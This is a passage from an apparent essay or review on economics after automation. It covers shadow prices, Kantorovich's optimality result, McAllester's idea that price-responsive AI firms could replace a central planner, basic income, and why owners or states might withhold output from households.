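where xᵢ is the amount of good i that reaches consumers and pᵢ is the price they pay for it. Goods that never reach consumers, such as steel, count for nothing by themselves. They get a "shadow price" from what they help to make. If an hour of robot time can make boots worth 30 or lamps worth 20, the hour has a shadow price of 30. Lamp-making then runs at a loss, so robots switch to boots until extra boots bring the price down. McAllester reviews Kantorovich's result that a plan meets the conditions for an optimum only if suitable shadow prices exist. At those prices, every process in use breaks even and no unused process would make a profit. Competing AI firms that respond to prices could therefore do the work of a central planner.

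This would restore consumer sovereignty, at least for consumers with money. McAllester accepts that rich people would get more "votes" and suggests that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income. The model covers a single moment, so it can't show how much to invest for later, which was Feldman's main question. It also gives the owners of the machines no reason to adopt this goal.

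Some owners might choose to share the output. Even a slightly generous owner might give enough to keep households at their original level of consumption, which would take only 6.5 per cent of output in the tenfold example and 0.65 per cent after hundredfold growth.

Past rulers often refused to spend more on households even when they could afford to. Ceaușescu kept consumption low after repaying Romania's foreign debt, and North Korea's government bought fighter jets while relying on foreign food aid. An arms race also makes such spending harder. If two states with automated armies each fear that the other will grow faster, both have a reason to put all their spare output into more machines.
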